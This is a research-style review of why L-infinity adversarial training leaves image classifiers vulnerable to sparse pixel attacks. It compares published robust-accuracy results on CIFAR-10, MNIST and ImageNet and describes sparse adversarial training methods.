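# Why L-infinity adversarial training leaves image classifiers vulnerable to sparse attacks

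## What do L0, L1 and L-infinity attacks allow, and what does adversarial training protect?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, although a person would still give it the original label. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on such pictures. Its usual form uses tiny changes to every pixel. Researchers have since asked how well classifiers trained this way resist an attacker who changes only a few pixels but can change those by any amount.

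Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to a picture that most increased a deep network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change could make the network misclassify the picture. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that such changes are small but deliberately worst-case, unlike random noise. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation.

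### Threat models

An attacker with no limits could replace the image of a panda with one of a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct label. Asking whether a classifier resists attack therefore makes sense only once we specify what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides this specification into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and points out that without it, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Here, an attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. We use "threat model" to mean only the attacker's capabilities, which are the set of changes the attacker may make to an input, and "budget" to mean the limit on the size of those changes.

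A budget should be small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a budget that is too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

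### Four ways to measure a change

To a classifier a picture is a long list of numbers, its coordinates. A greyscale picture has one coordinate per pixel, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. A change to the picture is a list of the same length, and its size depends on the measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the family of measures that most of the literature uses, the p-norms:

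$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p = 1 gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes over all coordinates, and p = 2 gives the L2 norm, the straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, the largest change dominates the sum, which gives the L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any coordinate. L0 is the number of coordinates that change. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but it is still called one.

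An example with four coordinates shows how much these measures can differ. The first three are the red, green and blue values of one pixel, and the fourth is the red value of the pixel next to it.

| Change | Coordinate L0 | Pixel L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) | 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The first change is smaller than the second by either L0 count, but much larger by L1, L2 and L-infinity. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 would allow only the second change, while a limit of one changed pixel would allow only the first.

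The two L0 columns differ because pixel L0 counts a pixel once, however many of its colour channels change. Carlini and Wagner adopted this measure because they did not consider it meaningful for an attacker to be able to alter one colour plane of an image but not the others. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) follows the same convention. The difference matters when comparing papers, because a budget of 20 pixels in a colour image allows changes to up to 60 coordinates.

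An L-infinity attack with budget ε may change every coordinate of the image by up to ε, which produces a dense perturbation, a faint pattern over the whole image. An L0 attack may change at most k pixels, but it can set each to any value in the image range, so black can become white. This sparse perturbation is often visible, and Zhong and Liu mention physical counterparts such as broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on road signs. An L1 attack limits the total change, which may be concentrated in a few coordinates or spread thinly over many. L1 is the closest to L0 of the norms that are easy to optimise over, but Zhong and Liu warn that an L1 limit does not guarantee a sparse perturbation.

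### Adversarial training and PGD

Ordinary training adjusts the weights of a network to reduce its average loss on clean images, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The product is a standard model. Goodfellow and colleagues had already added adversarial examples to the training of a network for handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a single objective:

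$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image drawn from the data distribution D, y for its correct label, δ for the change and S for the threat model. In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss for this image and these weights. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

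Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so an attack has to approximate it. The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which indicates for each coordinate whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would increase the loss.
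3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set, by cutting any change larger than ε down to ε and any value outside the image range back to its edge. Then return to the second step.

For the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Suppose a coordinate has the value 100, the random start moves it to 103, and the gradient points towards a higher value at every step. The first three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection cuts 109 back to 108, where it stays. A coordinate with an original value of 250 can only reach 255, the maximum pixel value.

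During training, this loop runs on each batch of images against the current weights. The perturbed images then replace the clean ones in an ordinary weight update. With seven attack steps per update, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the update by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input is also a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold here, because common network layers are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum.

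The same method is hard to apply to sparse perturbations. The L-infinity set is convex, so the average of two allowed changes is also allowed. This does not hold for the L0 set. Under a 20-pixel budget, if one change alters 20 pixels and another alters 20 different ones, their average alters 40 and exceeds the budget. According to Zhong and Liu, this is why plain PGD usually fails to find strong sparse perturbations efficiently, and why finding them requires specialized attacks.

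### What the training covers

Any guarantee from adversarial training covers only the changes in S, the set that appears in the training objective. If the loss is low for every change in S, no attack restricted to S can succeed. In practice, training does not establish this, because PGD samples S rather than searching all of it. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better than PGD within the same budget, which is a reason to trust the approximation but not a proof.

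The adversarial training objective covers only perturbations in S. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, S includes some sparse perturbations, such as those that change 20 pixels by 8/255 each, but none that turn a black pixel white. A network may happen to resist such large changes, but it wasn't trained to do so. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) states more generally that successful defences are typically tailored to one type of perturbation and offer no guarantee against others.

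Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break a defence, because the defender never claimed to withstand it. By this standard, a successful sparse attack does not break a defence meant only for L-infinity attacks. They also call attacks outside the threat model important and useful research, since they may reveal that the defence has limited value in practice.

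### Measuring robustness

Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the fraction of data points for which the classifier predicts the correct class under every allowed change. Computing that fraction exactly is generally intractable, and for p-norm budgets it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run attacks and report the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both unmodified and under every attack they tried.

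Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For example, if a model correctly labels 850 of 1,000 test images and an attack makes it misclassify 300 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 55%. If a second attack succeeds on 40 of the remaining 550, the figure falls to 51%. Further attacks can lower it but never raise it, and the last 510 images may have survived only because nobody has tried the right attack. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since 510 is 60% of the 850 images the model originally labeled correctly. Other methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues observe that these often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

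Attacks also differ in the information they use about the model. A white-box attack, such as PGD, uses the model's gradients and so needs full access to its weights. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, for instance by trying random changes and keeping those that make the correct label less likely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*. White-box evaluation is now the most common kind. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this is because it permits the strongest attacks and hence the most accurate measurement. Carlini and colleagues also argue, borrowing from cryptography, that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because such secrets rarely last.

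In principle, a model that is robust to an attacker with full access is also robust to one with less. But a particular white-box attack can miss adversarial examples that a black-box attack finds, especially under gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. Careful evaluations therefore use both white-box and black-box attacks. AutoAttack, the standard test for L-infinity and L2 budgets, runs three gradient-based attacks and then a black-box one. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

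### Datasets, budgets and public models

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, so each pixel is one coordinate. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, which researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Pixels | Coordinates | Usual L-infinity budget (values from 0 to 1) |
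|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 = 784 | 784 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 3,072 | 8/255, about 0.031 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 = 50,176 | 150,528 | 4/255, about 0.016 |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets are the ones Mądry and colleagues used for training. RobustBench, a public benchmark set up by Croce and colleagues, uses the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values. Its leaderboards rank models by accuracy under AutoAttack. When RobustBench was published, they covered L-infinity and L2 budgets and common image corruptions such as noise, but not L0 or L1. To keep the ranking reliable, the organisers exclude models with zero gradients, random behaviour, or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because these features tend to make attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

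The Model Zoo is the most useful part of RobustBench for studying sparse attacks, because anyone can load a network that was trained against dense perturbations and attack it in a way its makers did not plan for. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) includes five such L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models in its evaluation, with a budget of 20 pixels, each free to take any value. This limits the attack to about 2% of the image, but a single coordinate can move up to about 32 times as far as the training allowed. A model that resists changes of 8/255 on all 3,072 coordinates may therefore fail when 20 of the 1,024 pixels change freely.

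## How often do a few changed pixels fool L-infinity-trained classifiers?

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who may change 20 pixels can fool publicly available L-infinity-trained classifiers on more than 90% of the images they otherwise label correctly. The most recent measurements come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which compares two strong sparse attacks. The older, sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), runs two versions of a white-box attack and one black-box attack, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. The newer, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to choose which pixels to swap in and out of the perturbation, and keeps a swap only if the network's actual output moves closer to a misclassification. GRS and each of the three attacks in sAA had 10,000 steps per image.

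### Twenty pixels on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 tests cover nine networks from RobustBench, five with L-infinity adversarial training and four with L2 adversarial training. Eight are convolutional networks, and the ninth, XCiT-S12, is a transformer. The tests used images 2,000 to 3,999 of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 1,000 of these for the larger networks (the WideResNets and XCiT). None of these images were used to tune GRS. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at 20 pixels. In the last column, an image counts as broken if either GRS or sAA broke it.

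| Network | Trained against | GRS | sAA | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, PreAct ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 4.6 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 5.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | L-infinity | 3.4 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | L-infinity | 3.1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | 8.5 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Rade, PreAct ResNet-18 | L2 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
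| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | L2 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | L2 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-28-10 | L2 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 11.1 |

The L-infinity-trained networks keep 3.1 to 8.5% accuracy under GRS and 5.2 to 8.9% under sAA. These figures are upper bounds, so the combined column, at 2.6 to 7.4%, is the best estimate of the three. It is probably still too high, because each attack broke some images that the other missed.

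Two networks trained on sparse attacks keep 34.8% and 58.0% accuracy under GRS when 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels can be changed freely. Enough of the image therefore survives for a classifier to do much better than L-infinity-trained ones.

Zhong and Liu tested eight of these nine networks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. They also report clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images that a network labels correctly, so we can calculate how many of those images the attacks caused it to mislabel. All robust accuracies below are percentages under sAA.

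| Network | Trained against | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | Share of correct images broken at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | nothing (standard) | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Gowal | L-infinity | 87.4 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 94 |
| Sehwag | L-infinity | 84.6 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 92 |
| Cui | L-infinity | 92.2 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 93 |
| Wang | L-infinity | 92.4 | 22.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 94 |
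| Rade | L2 | 90.6 | 34.5 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 92 |
| Sehwag | L2 | 89.8 | 30.6 | 13.8 | 4.9 | 95 |
| Wang | L2 | 95.2 | 43.1 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 89 |
| Rebuffi | L2 | 91.8 | 43.8 | 25.5 | 14.1 | 85 |

At 20 pixels, the two sets of sAA figures differ by at most 1.2 points for any network. This agreement is a good check on the evaluation, but a limited one because both groups attacked the same public networks with the same method. Low clean accuracy does not explain the low robust accuracy. Cui's and Wang's L-infinity-trained networks label about 92% of clean images correctly, but misclassify 93 to 94% of those images under a 20-pixel attack.

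### How many more pixels the attacker needs

A standard model is far easier to break. The standard PreAct ResNet-18 in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* keeps about 6% robust accuracy at 5 pixels and 0.1% at 10. The same paper varies the budget for several networks, so this model can be compared with Gowal's L-infinity-trained network of the same architecture. The figures are robust accuracy in percent under sAA, and a dash marks a budget not tested for that network.

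| Pixels changed | Standard, PreAct ResNet-18 | L-infinity, Gowal PreAct ResNet-18 | L2, Sehwag ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6 | – | – |
| 5 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| 8 | 0.6 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 31.3 |
| 15 | – | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 20 | – | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 30 | – | 0.7 | 0.0 |

An attacker has to change three to four times as many pixels to do the same damage to the L-infinity-trained network as to the standard model. The standard model's accuracy is 20.6% with 3 pixels changed, close to the L-infinity-trained network's 23.6% with 10. At 5 pixels the standard model keeps 5.7%, about what the L-infinity-trained network keeps at 20, and at 8 pixels it keeps 0.6%, close to the L-infinity-trained network's 0.7% at 30. Some of the difference in pixels needed may come from the training data, because Gowal and colleagues also trained on artificially generated images.

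On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training raises the number of pixels an attacker must change, but it does not make a classifier robust to 20-pixel attacks. The results contradict the stronger claim that L-infinity training makes a classifier more vulnerable to sparse attacks than ordinary training does, at every pixel budget where both were tested. At 5 pixels, the L-infinity-trained network keeps 44.3% accuracy and the standard one 5.7%, a gap far too large to be chance.

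L2 training helps more than L-infinity training at 10 pixels. In Zhong and Liu's results, every L2-trained network keeps more accuracy at this budget than every L-infinity-trained one. Two of the research groups each trained one architecture against both norms, which allows a closer comparison. At 10 pixels, Sehwag's ResNet-18 keeps 30.6% accuracy with L2 training and 25.0% with L-infinity training, while Wang's WideResNet keeps 43.1% and 22.6%, respectively. At 20 pixels the advantage is no longer consistent. Wang's L2-trained network is still ahead, but Sehwag's two networks are nearly equal, at 3.9% and 4.2%, against GRS and sAA combined. L2 training does not cover these attacks either, because turning one black pixel white changes the image by about 1.7 in the L2 norm, more than three times the training budget of 0.5.

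### Earlier experiments

Researchers had reached similar figures by 2019 but described them more pessimistically. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) introduced an attack that looks for the smallest sparse change that fools a network, with no fixed limit on the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels (about 13) against a standard ResNet-18 and 2.44% (about 25) against an L-infinity-trained one. Clean accuracy was 92.74% for the standard network and 82.17% for the L-infinity-trained one.

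Modas and colleagues concluded that L-infinity training does not significantly improve robustness to sparse perturbations. However, the number of pixels SparseFool changed to fool the classifier nearly doubled, a change in the same direction as the newer results. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ratio because SparseFool minimizes the L1 norm instead of the pixel count, so it often changes more pixels than necessary. In the same experiments, a much slower attack, run on only 100 images, fooled the standard ResNet-18 by changing about 0.2% of the pixels, or two pixels.

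Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, fixed the budget instead and measured robust accuracy on 500 images. Their strongest attack on CIFAR-10 was CornerSearch, a black-box method that first tries extreme colours at every pixel separately and then combines the most promising changes. They trained the same eight-layer convolutional architecture in several ways and allowed 10 changed pixels:

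| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under CornerSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.38 | 2.2 |
| L-infinity | 79.90 | 10.8 |
| L2 | 80.44 | 13.8 |
| Sparse | 82.31 | 46.0 |

In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results, L-infinity training gave some protection against an L0 attack. The L-infinity-trained network withstood the attack on 54 of the 500 images, compared with 11 for the standard network and 230 for the network trained on sparse attacks. Croce and Hein wrote that L-infinity training "does not help" against L0 attacks, which makes more sense when the comparison is with the network trained on sparse attacks.

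Later L-infinity-trained networks do considerably better against the same attack. When Zhong and Liu ran CornerSearch with 10 pixels on 1,000 images, the four newer networks kept 36.7 to 40.9% accuracy. A standard network kept 3.2%, close to Croce and Hein's 2.2%, so the rise is probably not due to a weaker version of the attack. Better L-infinity training methods, larger networks and additional training data could each have contributed, but the experiments do not separate their effects. The newer networks are still far from secure, since sAA reduces their accuracy to between 22.6 and 25.0% with the same 10-pixel limit.

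The only result here that supports the stronger claim, that L-infinity training makes networks more vulnerable to sparse attacks, comes from MNIST. Croce and Hein attacked Mądry and colleagues' published standard and L-infinity-trained networks, changing at most 15 of the 784 pixels. CornerSearch, a black-box attack, left the standard network with 9.2% robust accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one with 0.0%. The Pointwise Attack, also black-box, left them with 25.6% and 1.6%. Two gradient-based attacks gave the opposite ranking, but they largely failed on the L-infinity-trained network, leaving it with 60.0% and 96.0% robust accuracy, compared with 0.0% under CornerSearch.

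It is uncertain how much worse the L-infinity-trained network is. The strongest single attack on the standard network was gradient-based and left 18 of the 500 images (3.6%) correctly classified. Combining all the attacks might have reduced that figure, perhaps to zero. The two networks' true robust accuracies at 15 pixels therefore differ by at most 3.6 points on these images. A test at two or three pixels, where neither network's accuracy would be close to zero, would show much more clearly whether L-infinity training did harm. Even a clear result on MNIST would not carry over to colour photographs, because the CIFAR-10 experiments suggest the opposite.

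### ImageNet

ImageNet images are much larger, so budgets of 20, 50 and 100 pixels are only about 0.04%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports robust accuracy, in percent, at all three budgets for one standard network and four L-infinity-trained ones, using 1,000 validation images and again 10,000 steps.

| Network | GRS, 20 pixels | GRS, 50 | GRS, 100 | GRS and sAA combined, 20 | Combined, 50 | Combined, 100 |
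|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Salman ResNet-18, L-infinity | 10.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Salman ResNet-50, L-infinity | 20.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 16.9 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Wong ResNet-50, L-infinity | 16.9 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 14.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Debenedetti XCiT-S12, L-infinity | 44.6 | 26.4 | 14.5 | 42.9 | 23.4 | 11.7 |

The three ResNet-50s give the fairest comparison between standard and L-infinity training because they share an architecture. At 20 pixels they perform similarly. The standard network keeps 17.2% and the two L-infinity-trained networks keep 20.3% and 16.9%, and with only 1,000 images, differences of a point or two mean little. At 50 pixels the L-infinity-trained networks keep 7.7% and 6.7%, compared with 3.3% for the standard network, and at 100 pixels they keep about as much as the standard network does at 50. The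 benefit of L-infinity training is therefore smaller and less regular than on CIFAR-10.

These figures may understate the benefit of L-infinity training because robust accuracy is a share of all test images, including those a network misclassifies without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained networks had lower clean accuracy than the standard one. If the same is true on ImageNet, the trained networks kept a larger share of the images they could classify before the attack. The tests do not include clean accuracies for ImageNet, so the size of this effect is unknown.

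### Is XCiT an exception because of its architecture or its training?

The transformer XCiT-S12 withstands sparse attacks better than the three L-infinity-trained convolutional networks on ImageNet. With 50 changed pixels, its robust accuracy under GRS is 26.4%, while theirs is 4.0 to 7.7%. It is still vulnerable to larger budgets. At 100 pixels its robust accuracy falls to 14.5%, within the convolutional networks' range of 10.5 to 20.3% at 20 pixels, so an attacker needs roughly five times as many pixels to reduce XCiT-S12 to a similar accuracy.

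Higher clean accuracy cannot explain the whole gap between XCiT and the convolutional networks, and the attack results show this even without the clean accuracies. Only correctly classified images can survive an attack, so a network's clean accuracy is at least the share of images that survive the weakest attack on it. For Salman's ResNet-50, 36.6% of the images survived one weak attack at 50 pixels, so the 7.7% that survive GRS are at most 21% of the images it classified correctly. The same calculation gives at most 21% for Wong's ResNet-50 and 15% for Salman's ResNet-18. For XCiT, the share is at least 26.4%, even if it classified every clean image correctly. These bounds assume the lowest clean accuracy consistent with the attacks for the convolutional networks and perfect clean accuracy for XCiT, so the real gap is almost certainly wider.

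The attacks might also work less well on a transformer, which would make XCiT look more robust than it is. At 50 pixels, GRS broke 50 images that sAA missed, and sAA broke 30 that GRS missed, so neither attack is close to finding every image that can be broken. But the combined figure is still 23.4%, and repeating GRS from three random starts changed the result very little. The gradient also doesn't seem to be less useful on XCiT. Late in the first 1,000 steps, swaps suggested by the gradient were 1.6 times as likely as random ones to improve the attack on XCiT, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 times on the three convolutional networks. If misleading gradients explained XCiT's result, we would expect this ratio to be lower on XCiT than on the convolutional networks.

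XCiT's advantage could still come from its architecture or its training. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained an XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10, where it again does best among the L-infinity-trained networks, but by much less, with 8.5% under GRS at 20 pixels against 3.1 to 5.0% for the others. Rebuffi's L2-trained convolutional network does better still, at 11.8%. So a transformer architecture does not by itself guarantee a large advantage, and a convolutional network can match XCiT on small images if it is trained differently. The architecture may matter more on large images, where each changed pixel is a smaller part of the scene, but two XCiT networks are too few to establish that.

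The main difficulty is that XCiT differs from the convolutional networks in both architecture and training recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues developed a recipe for robust vision transformers, while Salman's and Wong's groups trained ResNets in their own ways. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes no XCiT with standard training, no other transformer, and no ResNet trained with the XCiT recipe. The simplest first test would be to attack a standard XCiT-S12 with 20 pixels. If it kept far more than the standard ResNet-50's 17.2%, the architecture would explain at least part of the exception. If it kept about the same, the more likely cause would be the recipe or its combination with the architecture, and training a ResNet-50 with that recipe could help separate the two.

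## Does training against sparse attacks protect against small dense ones?

Training against sparse attacks gives substantial protection against small dense ones on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST, at least at the budgets Tramèr and Boneh chose. They trained separate networks against L1 and L-infinity attacks and tested each against both. L1 attacks only approximate sparse ones. Other researchers have trained networks directly on changes to a few pixels, but their main evaluations use only sparse attacks.

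### L1 training on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training against L1 attacks uses the usual loop with a different attack step. For a given amount of L1 change, the loss increases fastest when all the change goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient. Plain PGD therefore changes one coordinate per step, which makes it very slow. Tramèr and Boneh's attack, SLIDE, changes a share of the coordinates, those with the largest gradients, by equal amounts and then projects the total change back within the L1 limit. During training they picked this share at random for each attack, between 0.5 and 20% (about 15 to 610 of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image), because a network trained with a fixed share overfitted.

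The networks below all have the wide ResNet architecture that Mądry and colleagues used. The figures are percentages of 1,000 test images. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever norm works on each image.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L1, 2000/255 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |

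Each network is less accurate than the other under the attack it wasn't trained on, but the gap is much larger for the L-infinity-trained network. Under L-infinity attack, the L1-trained network is three quarters as accurate as the L-infinity-trained one. Under L1 attack, the L-infinity-trained network is only a quarter as accurate as the L1-trained one. Their clean accuracy differs by about one point, which explains almost none of this asymmetry.

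The last column shows that when the attacker can choose either norm, the L1-trained network's accuracy is only 0.3 points lower than under the L-infinity attack alone, or three images out of 1,000. Almost every image that withstood the L-infinity attack also withstood the L1 attacks. Of these two networks, the L1-trained one is the better choice against both attacks, although training on both norms does somewhat better.

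The L1 budget does not cover the L-infinity attack. Moving all 3,072 coordinates by 4/255 makes a total change of about 48, six times the L1 budget of 7.8. The 53.4% therefore reflects protection that the training objective was not designed to provide. This protection may come from how SLIDE spreads its changes. If it divides the budget equally among 610 coordinates, each moves by about 3.3/255, so some of the training images may have looked much like images under a partial L-infinity attack. The experiments do not test this explanation, but training another network with only the sparsest SLIDE steps could check it.

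The size of the gap also depends on the budgets. The L-infinity-trained network's accuracy of 16.4% would fall with a larger L1 budget and rise with a smaller one. The two budgets seem about equally hard for a network trained on the same attack it is tested on, which keeps 71.0% accuracy in one case and 66.2% in the other. But the L-infinity budget of 4/255 is half the now usual 8/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the L1-trained network's accuracy at 8/255 cannot be higher than 53.4% on these images and is probably much lower.

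### Why does L1 training fail completely on MNIST?

Tramèr and Boneh repeated the comparison on MNIST with a small convolutional network and included L2 attacks. The figures are again percentages of 1,000 test images.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

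Training against L1 attacks also protects quite well against L2 attacks, and vice versa. Neither helps against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3, where the L1-trained network does no better than the standard one.

The budgets are further apart on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Moving all 784 MNIST pixels by 0.3 adds up to about 235, more than 23 times the L1 budget, compared with about six times on CIFAR-10. The L1-trained network therefore faced a dense attack much further from anything in its training. A network can still withstand a budget of 0.3, since the L-infinity-trained one keeps 91.1% accuracy, although it does badly under L1 and L2 attacks.

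That network also uses a defence that suits MNIST unusually well. Tramèr and Boneh inspected its first layer and found filters that respond only when a pixel value passes about 0.3 or 0.7. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 can rarely push one across either threshold. An L1 attacker can easily do so by making larger changes to fewer pixels, so such filters are of little use in L1 training. Colour photographs contain many intermediate values, so this defence would not work on them.

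The 0.0% accuracy is therefore good evidence that L1 training provides no defence at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but it doesn't show what happens at smaller budgets. The L1 budget covers every L-infinity perturbation of a 784-pixel image below about 0.013, so the training should help there. Accuracy must collapse somewhere between 0.013 and 0.3, and testing several budgets in that range could show where.

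Two other groups also found that robustness to attacks in one norm often doesn't carry over to others. Tramèr and Boneh report that the MNIST models of Schott and colleagues are each highly robust to either L-infinity or L2 attacks, but never to both. They also report that Kang and colleagues found that training ImageNet models on L-infinity, L1 or L2 attacks did not make them robust to the other two types. Kang and colleagues' L1 attack was much weaker than SLIDE when Tramèr and Boneh ran both on undefended networks. Any L1 accuracies measured with it could therefore be too high, and robustness may carry over to L1 even less than those accuracies suggest.

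### Is L1 training a good substitute for training on few pixels?

L1-trained networks are only moderately robust when an attacker can change a few pixels freely. Zhong and Liu tested two of them on CIFAR-10, along with four networks trained on sparse attacks. All six use PreAct ResNet-18. The robust accuracies are percentages measured under sAA with 20 changed pixels.

| Training | Clean | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
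|---|---|---|
| L1, using L1-APGD | 80.7 | 16.9 |
| L1, using Fast-EG-L1 | 76.2 | 16.8 |
| Sparse, using PGD0 | 77.5 | 2.4 |
| Sparse, using PGD0 and the TRADES loss | 90.0 | 4.5 |
| Sparse, using sPGD (sAT) | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| Sparse, using sPGD and the TRADES loss (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 61.7 |

In the same tests, the L1-trained networks do better than the L-infinity-trained ones, which kept 5.3 to 6.7% accuracy, but much worse than sAT and sTRADES. They fall short of sAT and sTRADES partly because their L1 training budget was 12, whereas changing 20 colour pixels from black to white is an L1 change of 60. We therefore cannot assume that networks trained on sparse attacks would resist L-infinity attacks as well as Tramèr and Boneh's L1-trained network did.

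The results with PGD0 show that the choice of training attack matters as much as the choice of threat model. PGD0 takes an ordinary gradient step and then keeps only the allowed number of changed pixels, and it tends to get stuck on poor choices of pixels. Although both networks trained with PGD0 were trained against sparse attacks, they are less robust to 20-pixel attacks than L-infinity-trained networks.

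### How sAT and sTRADES train

The two successful methods use Sparse-PGD (sPGD), which handles the choice of pixels separately from the choice of colours. It works as follows:

1. Give every pixel a random colour change and a random score.
2. Apply the changes only at the k pixels with the highest scores, and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move the colour changes by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss, and cut off any values outside the image range. Adjust the scores with their own gradient, so that more useful pixels rise in the ranking.
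4. If the attack has not succeeded and the chosen pixels have stayed the same for several steps, draw new random scores. Then return to the second step.

The scores can change gradually even though each pixel is either perturbed or not, so the attack can use gradients in a set where plain PGD has trouble.

For training, Zhong and Liu cut sPGD from 10,000 steps to 20. They had it draw new scores after ten steps on the same pixels rather than three, because frequent restarts use up too much of a short attack. They also gave the attack a larger budget in training than in testing, which for CIFAR-10 meant 120 pixels (about 12% of the image) instead of 20.

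sAT puts the resulting images into ordinary adversarial training. sTRADES uses a different loss, called TRADES, which adds two terms. One is the usual loss on the clean image, and the other grows with the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the perturbed image. On CIFAR-10 this gives both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than sAT.

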